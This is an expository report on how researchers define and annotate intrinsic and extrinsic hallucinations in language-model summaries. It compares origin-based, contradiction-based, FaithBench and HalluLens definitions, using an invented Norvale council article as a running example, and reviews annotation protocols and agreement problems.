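# Intrinsic and extrinsic errors in language-model summaries: definitions, labelling and agreement

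## What the two labels describe

Summaries written by language models nearly always read well, but they do not always match the source, meaning the document the model was given to summarise. Researchers sort the mismatches into two types. An intrinsic error misrepresents terms or concepts that are in the source. An extrinsic error adds information that is absent from the source. Both are unsupported content, meaning anything in a summary that the source neither states nor implies. Many papers call this hallucination.

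Much of this vocabulary goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, a study in which trained annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence news summaries. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use both labels in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, where they build tests for each type, but they remark that different parts of the literature use the terms differently. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported an analysis which found that one in nine factual claims in those summaries had no support in the pages cited for it. Such a claim may garble something on the cited page or have no connection with it, and a single rate does not show how many claims are of each kind.

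### Why a fluent summary can be wrong

The simplest summarisers produce extractive summaries, which copy a few important sentences from the source. An extractive summary can mislead by leaving things out, but every sentence in it appears in the source. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) defines an abstractive summary as a compressed paraphrase, possibly with words that the source does not contain. The summariser generates each word of an abstractive summary, so any word can be wrong.

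Their own system produced one example. A news story reported that broccoli sprouts contain a chemical that kills the bacteria behind most stomach cancers, and the model wrote the headline "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria". The headline is grammatical and nearly every word has some basis in the story, but it reverses the meaning.

Part of the explanation lies in how such models learn. A summariser produces its text one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In training it receives an article *D* together with a reference summary, usually a human-written one, with words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise this quantity:

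$$\log p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid D) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, D)$$

The sum grows as the model gives more probability to the reference's words. No term measures whether *D* supports a word. A model that gets a twenty-word summary right except for one person's name scores lower on one of the twenty terms, just as it would for a clumsy preposition. Maynez and colleagues argue that this is why a text can be inconsistent with its source and still have a fairly high likelihood.

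The reference summaries also cause problems, and they differ considerably between the two news datasets used in much of the research. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that journalists wrote to go above them. About 36% of the words in those sentences don't appear in the article below. Nallapati and colleagues' version of CNN/DailyMail pairs roughly 312,000 news stories with the bullet-point highlights that the two outlets printed alongside them, about 53 words per story. These summaries stay closer to the text, and Narayan and colleagues found that about 17% of their words were new.

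Summary words that do not appear in the article are often harmless paraphrase. In XSum, which uses the article's opening sentence as the summary, many carry new facts because the journalist put a name or a date in that sentence and did not repeat it below. When Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the journalists' sentences for 500 articles, all three agreed on at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of the sentences. A model trained on such pairs is rewarded for adding facts that are not in the article. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch between article and summary "source-reference divergence" and treat it as the main way training data cause hallucination.

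This applies to models trained specifically to imitate reference summaries. Today's general-purpose models go through much further training, so the argument probably explains less of what they do.

### A worked example

Suppose that a local paper prints the following, which is invented, as is the town:

> The Norvale council voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street library. Councillor Tom Reed proposed the closure. Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed it.

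Suppose also that the article is accurate but leaves out two facts: the library opened in 1931, and Ruiz was deputy mayor until January.

A summary that begins "Mayor Tom Reed proposed closing the library" contains a clear intrinsic error. "Mayor" and "Tom Reed" both appear in the article, but the model has given Reed an office that belongs to Ruiz. Another summary reads "The council voted to close the Mill Street library, which opened in 1950". The article gives no opening date, so the date is a clear extrinsic error. It is also false, but readers couldn't discover that from the article.

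Real summaries go wrong in much the same ways. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues was about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One model wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", the same kind of mistake as in the Tom Reed example. Another called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", using a first name that did not appear in the article. A third correctly placed the election in 2016, a year that the article did not mention. The annotation scheme classes both "Nigel" and "2016" as extrinsic errors, so the label can apply to true information.

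### Faithful and factual

That last case depends on the difference between faithfulness and factuality, both of which people commonly call "accuracy". A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true in the world. Summaries contain statements that are both, neither, or only one of the two.

| Source | Statement in the summary | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
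| Norvale article | The council voted 7 to 4 to close the library. | Yes | Yes |
| Norvale article | The library opened in 1931. | No | Yes |
| Norvale article | The library opened in 1950. | No | No |
| A text that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 | Google dates from 2001. | Yes | No |

The Google row adapts an example from Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), *The Map of Misbelief*, in which the model answers 1998, which is the right year but contradicts the source text. They conclude that the split between faithful and factual is inadequate because it automatically counts any correct output as faithful. That follows only if an evaluator uses one scale for both properties. If the evaluator judges them separately, the answer is factual but unfaithful. The example does show that a true statement can misrepresent its source and so still be an intrinsic error.

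Some papers don't distinguish "factual" from "faithful". Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the source as "the fact", so "factual" means what "faithful" means in this report. To interpret a reported factuality score, readers need to know which meaning the paper uses.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example in which the label depends on what the evaluator treats as the truth. A model is given a text in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A summarisation researcher might well mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state what they treat as the truth and what takes precedence when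 the source and the world disagree. For a news summary, they give the source full precedence.

### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

"Supported by the source" is usually defined more precisely with terms from natural language inference, the task of judging how the meaning of one text relates to that of another. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) asked people to write sentences that a given text entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is, and contradicts it if the sentence must then be false. Otherwise, the sentence is neutral.

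The Norvale article entails "The council voted to close a library" and contradicts "The council voted to keep the Mill Street library open". "The library opened in 1931" and "The library opened in 1950" are both neutral, since the article gives no opening date.

"Mayor Tom Reed" contradicts the article only on the assumption that a town has one mayor at a time, since the article contains no statement that Reed isn't mayor. Williams and colleagues allowed for such assumptions by instructing writers to use their knowledge of the world as well as the text. Entailment in this field therefore relies on ordinary reading and is looser than logical proof.

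The source should entail the summary. Maynez and colleagues reverse this at one point ("Ideally a summary should entail the document"), which must be a slip, because one sentence can hardly entail a whole article. Elsewhere they score summaries by the probability that the document entails them.

Whether two texts contradict each other also depends on an unstated assumption about whether they describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) compares "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but are neutral if they refer to different boats. For summaries, it is nearly always sensible to assume the same event, because a summary is supposed to describe what its source describes. A summary that reports a 6 to 5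 vote in Norvale should therefore be labelled a contradiction, not treated as a report of a different meeting.

Even with such matters settled, people agree least on neutrality of the three. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Bowman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. They were comparing short sentences based on photo captions, which is much easier than comparing a summary with a full article.

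Researchers disagree about whether contradiction or the origin of the wrong words should decide the label. In the Norvale examples, the intrinsic error contradicts the source and the extrinsic error is a neutral statement, but harder cases don't fit this pattern.

### Stored knowledge

If the article has no opening date, "1950" must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from stored knowledge, which is what a model retains from training rather than reads in the source. The technical literature calls this parametric knowledge because it resides in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored knowledge may be right, as "1931" would be, or it may be wrong or out of date. A model can also produce a plausible date without having retained anything about the library.

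Stored knowledge can also conflict with the source. A model whose training data ended last year might associate Ana Ruiz with the title of deputy mayor, while the article calls Ruiz mayor. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that studies indicate models often ignore the text they are given in such conflicts. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a passage contradicted their stored knowledge, even on tasks that called for the passage alone. Performance did not drop on tasks that required no knowledge.

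Augenstein's group found that models readily accepted doctored text about facts that never change but accepted it less readily for facts that change regularly, the reverse of what most people would guess. The experiments used question answering, but if the same holds for summaries, old information is likely to survive in job titles like Ruiz's. The group also found that documents retrieved for real claims rarely contradict a model's memory outright, and that models reject what they read less often than artificial test sets suggest.

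### Why evaluators separate the types

One reason to separate the two types of error is to diagnose their causes. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors arise when a model represents the document poorly and so fails to connect facts from different parts of it. They associated extrinsic errors with a model that behaves more like a general text generator, with output only loosely tied to the source. If that is right, then a developer who sees mostly errors like "Mayor Tom Reed" should work on how the model represents documents. One who sees mostly errors like "opened in 1950" would instead need to examine the training summaries and the methods used to keep the output tied to the source.

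The label is weak evidence of what caused any single error. A model might write "Mayor Tom Reed" because it misread the article, or because its training text mentioned another Tom Reed who was a mayor, and the wording would be the same in either case. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes hallucinations to factors that interact across data preparation, training and generation, which is another reason to treat the label only as a clue to the cause.

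The case for checking the two kinds of error separately is stronger. An evaluator needs only the article to catch "Mayor Tom Reed". The article also shows that "1950" was added, but the evaluator needs a library record or other outside evidence to find out whether it is true. Evaluators then sort extrinsic errors by whether the information is true, was once true, or is false or uncheckable.

Different automatic detectors seem to suit the two kinds of error. Hajji and colleagues tested a method that samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. It was the best detector when a model lacked the relevant knowledge, presumably because a model's guesses vary from one sample to the next. It did poorly when the problem lay in the input text. On passages that contradicted themselves, it scored 0.47 at detecting one model's errors, where 0.5 is chance, while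 a method that tracks how much the model attends to the input scored 0.72. Their experiments used question answering, and they define an extrinsic error by what is missing from the training data, so the scores do not carry over directly to summaries.

"Mayor Tom Reed" is a mistake by any standard, but it is less clear whether to penalise "The library opened in 1931", which is true and might be useful to a reader in Norvale. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are factual and improve the summary, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Ji and colleagues say that summarisation has a very low tolerance for unsupported content. They give the example of a summary of a patient's information form, where an invented detail could put the patient at risk.

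## Choosing a definition before labelling

Suppose a summary of the Norvale article reports a vote of 9 to 2, but the article gives the vote as 7 to 4. The type of error depends on whose definitions the annotator follows. Some researchers would call it extrinsic because the figures 9 and 2 do not occur in the article, while others would call it intrinsic because those figures contradict the article. Both groups use the same two terms and trace them to Maynez and colleagues.

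### Sorting by origin

The word "hallucination" entered research on generated text through machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it first meant a translation unrelated to its source. Maynez and colleagues applied it to summaries and divided the errors by where the information came from. They describe intrinsic errors as "consequences of synthesizing content using the information present in the input document" and extrinsic errors as "model generations that ignore the source material altogether". The label therefore depends on whether the model made the wrong content from the source's own terms or from new ones.

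Their wording is ambiguous. The introduction to the same paper says that intrinsic errors come from "manipulating" information in the document, and extrinsic errors from adding information "not directly inferable" from it. But nobody can infer "Mayor Tom Reed" from the Norvale article either, so on that wording almost every error would be extrinsic. The phrase "ignore the source material altogether" would make too few errors extrinsic. A model that writes "The council voted 9 to 2 to close the Mill Street library" has the council, the decision and the library right, so it has not ignored the article altogether. Maynez and colleagues also describe intrinsic errors as using "terms or concepts" from the document. The result of the vote is arguably a concept in the article, in which case "9 to 2" misrepresents it and is intrinsic.

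The examples clarify the scheme more than its wording does. Maynez and colleagues label "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith" extrinsic, even though the article calls the candidate Zac. Like "9 to 2", "Nigel" is a new term that contradicts the article, so both are extrinsic on the most natural reading of their scheme.

The "2016" example is weaker because the article mentions that Boris Johnson will step down as mayor "next year". An annotator who knew that the article dated from 2015 could work out that this meant 2016, and would then have no error to label.

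### Sorting by contradiction

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, defined an intrinsic error as a fact that contradicts the source and an extrinsic error as one that is neutral towards it. They equated these with the two types in Maynez and colleagues' paper. Ji and colleagues (2022) similarly defined intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as output that "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source". They write that they adopt Maynez and colleagues' definition, and they do keep its general idea of a span that the source does not support. But unlike Maynez and colleagues, both papers separate the two types by whether the output contradicts the source, regardless of where the wrong words came from.

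This has become the usual definition. Liu and colleagues give it as the standard one in their history of the term, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) repeats it. So does *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), which illustrates an intrinsic error with a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. If the document never mentions Rome, an annotator who classifies errors by where their content came from would call that error extrinsic.

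Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, tried to use both criteria at once. They define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source because the model recombined information from it, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. An error such as "9 to 2", which contradicts the source with new material, fits neither definition. Neither does one of their own examples, in which the source reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it. They list this error as intrinsic although the source mentions no rejection, so in practice they seem to label by contradiction.

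A variant for dialogue systems is closer to sorting errors by origin. Ji and colleagues describe work by Dziri and colleagues on systems that draw on a database of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object (Tom Reed, proposed, closure). An error is intrinsic if the system misuses the subject or object of a stored fact, and extrinsic if no valid stored fact supports the output.

### Where the two definitions disagree

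Whether a statement uses the source's terms and whether the source contradicts it are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The article contradicts it | The article neither supports nor contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the article's terms** | "Mayor Tom Reed proposed the closure." Intrinsic under both definitions. | "Ruiz voted against the closure." Intrinsic by origin, extrinsic by contradiction. |
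| **Brings in new terms** | "The council voted 9 to 2." Extrinsic by origin, intrinsic by contradiction. | "The library opened in 1950." Extrinsic under both definitions. |

In the Ruiz example, the article reports only that the mayor opposed the closure. The model combined this with the council's vote to claim that Ruiz voted against the closure. This may look like a fair paraphrase, but in some towns the mayor has no vote or votes only to break a tie. The article neither makes the claim nor rules it out.

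The choice of definition matters because some of the best-known examples in the literature are cases of this kind. Maynez and colleagues label "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" intrinsic and give as their reason that the article does not confirm it, but the article does not rule it out either. An annotator who counts an error as intrinsic only if it contradicts the article should therefore label the phrase extrinsic and then check it against other sources. It was false, as Khan first became mayor in 2016. The mistake looks the same as "Mayor Tom Reed", but the word "former" removes the contradiction.

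Ji and colleagues' main example changes label in the other direction. The source dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary dates it to 2021. They call this error intrinsic, but under a definition based on origin it is extrinsic, because the year 2021 does not appear in the source.

Li and colleagues pair the same source with a summary that dates the approval to 2014. That year appears in the source as the date of the Ebola outbreak, so this error is intrinsic under both definitions. Sorting by origin therefore puts two wrong dates in different categories when only one of the wrong years appears elsewhere in the source. In a long source with many dates and figures, such a match will often be a coincidence.

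Sorting errors by whether they contradict the source also produces awkward cases, and Huang and colleagues give several. One of their typical intrinsic errors is a summary that says Jenny likes playing football, when the source reads "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football." But Jenny may well like both, so the summary doesn't contradict the source, and the error is extrinsic by their own definition.

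Their main example is a news story about an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. The summary puts the earthquake in central Italy, which they label a contradiction because the story has "north". But Lucca is in Tuscany, which Italy's official statistics count as part of central Italy. The summary also reports at least seven deaths and more than 100 injuries. They label this extrinsic because those casualties are not in the story, but the story includes the line "no immediate reports of injuries or damage". One annotator could reasonably call this a contradiction, while another could reply that such reports often arrive later.

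### Leaving true additions out

Under both definitions, an extrinsic error can be true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with human labels, however, excludes true additions from the extrinsic class. It classes a hallucination as "benign" if the source clearly does not support it but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning does, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. Other hallucinations are "unwanted", except for cases too disputable to classify. Unwanted content is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it in whole or in part, and extrinsic if it is "neither supported by the passage, nor inferrable from it, nor factual".

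With these labels, "The library opened in 1931" is benign and "The library opened in 1950" is extrinsic. An annotator can't assign the extrinsic label from the source alone, because the label depends on whether the claim is true. A low extrinsic count is also harder to interpret, since the models may have added little or may have added a lot that was true.

The same phrase can receive three different labels, depending on the definition. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never connects them. A journalist who knows the background writes "President Obama" in the summary. They call this intrinsic because both parts come from the article. If an intrinsic error has to contradict the article, the phrase is extrinsic. Under FaithBench's definitions, it would presumably be benign.

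True statements that contradict the source are harder to label. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage claims that water has a smell, and a model calls water odourless. They count this as a hallucination, but their scheme does not settle whether it is intrinsic, because the passage contradicts it, or benign, because world knowledge supports it. The annotator has to guess whether a reader would welcome the correction.

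### Extrinsic as a conflict with training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the definitions more drastically in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models. *HalluLens* keeps the two terms but compares the output with different texts. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and output that the input merely fails to support counts as inconsistent. An extrinsic hallucination is "not consistent with the training data".

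One of their reasons is that people now mostly give language models an instruction without a source document. If someone asks a model who relieved General MacArthur in 1951, it has no source document that could support or contradict its answer. The older extrinsic label would therefore apply to both right and wrong answers.

They also want to separate hallucination from factuality. Judging whether a statement is true requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or disputed, whereas one can in principle compare a model's output with what the model had access to. The remedies also differ. A model will hallucinate less if it declines to answer when its confidence is low, but this doesn't add to its knowledge, as giving it documents to read does.

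Their examples concern the Summer Olympics, as of December 2024:

- A model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Games. This is out of date, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination.
- A model answers that the latest Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is an extrinsic hallucination.
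- A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers "Paris". This is true, and it is an intrinsic hallucination.

*Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) had already used "extrinsic" for output with no basis in the training data and "in-context" for output that conflicts with a supplied text. Weng considered it too expensive to search the training data for every output and proposed world knowledge as a substitute. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. This is sensible, but it makes extrinsic errors harder to separate from factual errors, because checking answers against Wikipedia is much like checking whether they are true.

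Other researchers have since adopted the new meaning. Hajji and colleagues use it but credit it to the survey by Ji and colleagues, although that survey defines extrinsic output as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, explicitly follow Bang and colleagues. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality". This definition restores the test of truth that Bang and colleagues had removed, and it makes the Tokyo answer difficult to label because the answer agrees with the training data but not with reality.

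This definition makes nearly every error in a summary intrinsic. The Norvale article supports none of the four statements in the table above, so all four become intrinsic. Agnimo and colleagues apply the definition this way to RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that includes summaries. Human annotators had marked passages that conflict with the supplied text or lack support in it, and Agnimo and colleagues treat both kinds as intrinsic.

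Bang and colleagues' own wording is slightly less clear. They add that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination, and that description also fits "The library opened in 1950". But they say intrinsic hallucinations in summaries include statements that do not exist in the source, so they seem to intend the intrinsic label for this sentence.

The labels for the Norvale statements now look like this:

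| Statement | By origin | By contradiction | FaithBench | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Tom Reed proposed the closure | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| The council voted 9 to 2 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Ruiz voted against the closure | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Benign if true, otherwise extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| The library opened in 1931 (true) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Benign | Intrinsic |
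| The library opened in 1950 (false) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

Extrinsic rates from HalluLens cannot be compared with those from studies of summaries, because the models get no source to summarise in its extrinsic tests. One test consists of 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, and its hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model answered wrongly. Bang and colleagues report a rate of 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 48% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. These rates are close, but Llama declined to answer 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so GPT-4o answered about 43% of all questions wrongly and Llama about 8%.

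Another of the tests uses questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and GPT-4o failed to reject the premise 42% of the time. None of these figures indicates how often a model would add an opening date to a summary of the Norvale article. A model could do badly on all of these tests and still keep closely to a text it is given.

### Criticism and replies

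Van Deemter (2024) gives the most detailed criticism of the contradiction version in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, which deals mainly with systems that turn structured data into text. Suppose the data describe an Italian restaurant with low prices. One system writes "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which adds "veggie". Another writes "a veggie restaurant", which adds the same word and leaves out the cuisine and price. Both outputs are simply extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, but van Deemter points out that they could pose different risks to a user.

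Van Deemter proposes to ask about entailment in both directions. With *I* for the input, *O* for the output and ⊨ for "entails", there are five ordinary cases:

- *I* ⊨ *O* and *O* ⊨ *I*: the output matches the input.
- Only *I* ⊨ *O*: the output is too weak ("an Italian restaurant").
- Only *O* ⊨ *I*: the output is too strong ("an affordable veggie Italian restaurant").
- Neither entails the other, and they are compatible: the output is independent of the input ("a veggie restaurant").
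- Neither entails the other, and *I* ⊨ not-*O*: the output contradicts the input ("an affordable Norwegian restaurant").

This is tidier, but most of the gain disappears with summaries. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so it almost never entails its source, and van Deemter accepts that this half of the test would need changing. The "too strong" class would then be nearly empty, and almost all unsupported additions would count as independent. That leaves the distinction between independence and contradiction, which Ji and colleagues already make. Origin plays no part in the scheme, so "Norwegian" counts as a contradiction even though it is a new term.

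Van Deemter acknowledges the limits of a logical definition. If the data give a temperature above 22°C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. A literal-minded checker might also object that a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" mentions walls. Logic also doesn't take topic into account, so for the restaurant data "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as "a veggie restaurant". Sorting by origin works slightly better here, because the sentence about the cat ignores the source entirely.

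One of van Deemter's footnotes also applies to the later HalluLens definition. If all the data behind a model's answer count as its input, that input will tend to contradict itself, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by not counting an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Under this lenient rule, a model can repeat a false claim from a single web page without hallucinating.

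Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. One example is a basketball report that reads "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The game data support each sentence, so the definitions above give an annotator little reason to mark either one. Yet most readers would conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, and Reiter would count that false implication as a hallucination.

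Reiter also complains that the intrinsic and extrinsic labels don't capture how severe an error is. A false statement in a medical summary that a patient was vomiting could lead to bad care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

Hajji and colleagues defend the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" against the claim that "faithful" and "factual" would be enough. They argue that "faithful" and "factual" mix up where an error came from with the standard for judging it. Their argument relies on the HalluLens definitions, in which extrinsic errors reveal gaps in a model's knowledge, so it is less useful for labelling summaries.

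Liu and colleagues keep the word "hallucination" because it is too well established to replace, but they ask evaluators to state their assumptions. Once an evaluator has defined what counts as true, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. One objection they consider is that every field already has its own measures and remedies and so needs no common definition. They reply that a model can get better at matching its sources while getting facts wrong more often, and that a common framework explains this by showing that the two scores use different standards of truth.

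Their framework still leaves it unclear whether extrinsic errors count as hallucinations. In their example of a news summary, the article is treated as a complete and authoritative account. If "complete" means that anything missing from the article is false, even the true statement that the library opened in 1931 is a hallucination. If the opening date is merely unknown, "1950" isn't a hallucination. They do label one unsupported claim this way, in a question-answering example where the fictional country of Freedonia is said to have two million people. An evaluator who adopts the framework for summaries would have to decide explicitly whether missing information counts as false or unknown.

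### What speaks for each definition

Sorting errors by origin is practical because an annotator can often settle the label by searching the source for the wrong word. It also separates recombined material from invented material, which helps developers who want to study the two separately. It is the obvious choice for extending Maynez and colleagues' annotations or comparing new ones with them.

Sorting by contradiction better suits the evaluator's next step, which is checking statements against outside evidence. A summary that contradicts its source has misreported it, even if the summary's statement is true. For example, if the Norvale paper had printed the wrong result and the vote really was 9 to 2, the summary would still misrepresent the article. Only statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts need the outside check. Evaluators who sort by origin would check "9 to 2",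 which misreports the article whatever they find, but not "Ruiz voted against the closure", which may well be true. The drawback of sorting by contradiction is that annotators must agree on what counts as a contradiction, which can require a lot of background knowledge, as in the earthquake story.

The FaithBench version suits a company that mainly wants to know which errors would bother its users, if it can check facts before assigning labels. The HalluLens version suits tests of what models answer from memory, but it is of little use for studying summaries because it hardly divides their errors.

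Contradiction is probably the better default definition for a new study of summaries. Annotators can also record whether the wrong terms appear in the source, which takes little extra time and lets readers recover the counts under either definition. A citation to Maynez and colleagues doesn't reliably show which definition an existing study's annotators used. A safer check is to find an example in which the summary replaces a figure from the source with a new one and see which label it received.

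## Finding unsupported content and labelling it intrinsic or extrinsic

After an evaluator chooses a definition, annotators must find the errors before they can label them. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) used separate rounds of annotation for finding and labelling errors in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*. Their study is a useful model because they published their instructions along with their results.

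### A two-round protocol

Ramprasad and colleagues studied how well language models summarise documents outside the news. They drew 50 documents at random from each of three domains: news (XSum and CNN/DailyMail), US legislative bills, and medical articles from the PubMed database. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model from Google, each summarised all 150. "Zero-shot" in the paper's title means the models received an instruction but no example summaries. Both models are now old, but the protocol works just as well for newer ones.

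The documents had to be shorter than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Only about 200 of the available medical articles met that limit, so the medical sample probably consists of unusually short papers.

Two experts annotated each domain: linguists for news, attorneys for bills and medical doctors for PubMed. Ramprasad and colleagues hired them through the freelancing site Upwork at average rates of $30 to $50 an hour, and put the total cost at about $3,000.

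In the first round, the experts marked every summary sentence that contained unsupported information. In the second, they categorised those sentences using five options. One was for intrinsic errors. Three were for extrinsic errors and differed in what an internet search showed about the added information. The last was "other", which required a comment.

Maynez and colleagues asked annotators to mark unsupported spans and choose their types in the same task, after two pilot studies to practise the distinction. This is quicker than separate rounds, but an annotator who has to name a type immediately may skip an error that is hard to classify. Separate rounds also let a researcher see whether two annotators disagree about the presence of an error or only about its type.

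### Deciding what is unsupported

Ramprasad and colleagues told annotators to mark any information that was not explicitly in the source and that they could not readily infer "from the source alone". This rule allows paraphrase and simple inference, but not background knowledge.

Paraphrases are usually easy to judge. "The town is shutting a library" fairly restates the Norvale article, but "Reed led a campaign to close the library" does not, because the article reports only a proposal. Annotators can test a doubtful paraphrase by putting the source's wording back into the summary. If a reader would then believe something different, the paraphrase has added or changed information.

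Inferred content is harder to judge. Anyone can work out from a vote of 7 to 4 that the motion passed by three votes, but most inferences in real summaries are less certain. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) acknowledged that researchers had no standard rule for inferences and world knowledge, but added that the summarisers of the time rarely produced such tricky cases.

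*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) introduced a new type of error, "circumstantial inference". This is a plausible conclusion for which the conversation offers hints but no direct evidence. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". He probably is, but neither of them says so. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller model, but only 1% of those by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise.

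Summaries of conversations are prone to this kind of error because people leave out what they both already know. Ferracane and colleagues argue that such inferences can be reasonable in casual dialogue, though the inference in one of their own examples seems doubtful. Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, Cameron replies "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary calls Peyton a daughter. Cameron could just as well say "Honey" to a wife or husband. They also point out that wrongly inferring from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes matters much more than wrongly guessing how two people are related.

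Background knowledge raises a similar problem. Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as unsupported if the article does not identify Obama as president, even though nearly every reader could make the connection. Ferracane and colleagues told their annotators to leave common knowledge and logical inferences unmarked, so an annotator following those instructions would probably not mark "President Obama" and so would never label it as intrinsic or extrinsic.

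However, "common knowledge" is difficult to apply consistently. The errors in the same study include a summary with "Joe Biden" where the speaker said only "Biden", even though his first name is widely known. Expert annotators have a related difficulty. A doctor may leave an inference unmarked because it seems obvious to someone with medical training, even though the source alone does not support it.

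*AgenticSum* (2026), a paper on summarising clinical documents, uses the strictest test. It has a language model check summaries and tells the model to accept a statement only if the document states it explicitly and unambiguously. Anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge counts as unsupported.

The three tests give different results even for simple statements:

| Statement | Ferracane and colleagues | Ramprasad and colleagues | *AgenticSum* |
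|---|---|---|---|
| The motion passed by three votes | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| "President Obama", with no link in the article | Probably supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| "Their son Johnny" | Unsupported | Depends on what counts as "readily" | Unsupported |
| The library opened in 1931 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A strict test is easier to apply consistently and suits hospital use, but for news it would label many harmless calculations as unsupported. Ramprasad and colleagues' test seems a sensible default, provided that the instructions include several worked examples of inferences that pass and inferences that fail. Without these examples, annotators will each decide for themselves what "readily" means.

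Annotators also make plain mistakes, often by marking too much. *Real-World Summarization (2025)* describes a study in which this was a common problem and only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks. The researchers suspected that workers marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in a long source. If they are right, the risk in Ramprasad and colleagues' study was greater for the bills and medical articles, which averaged almost 80 sentences, than for the news articles, which averaged 26.

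Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, found further signs of unreliable marking when they combined six sets of human annotations and ran an automatic detector on them. The detector completely missed 2,524 of the human-marked spans. Huang and Lane used another model, GPT-5.4, to explain these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. No person checked its explanations, so the figure is only a rough guide.

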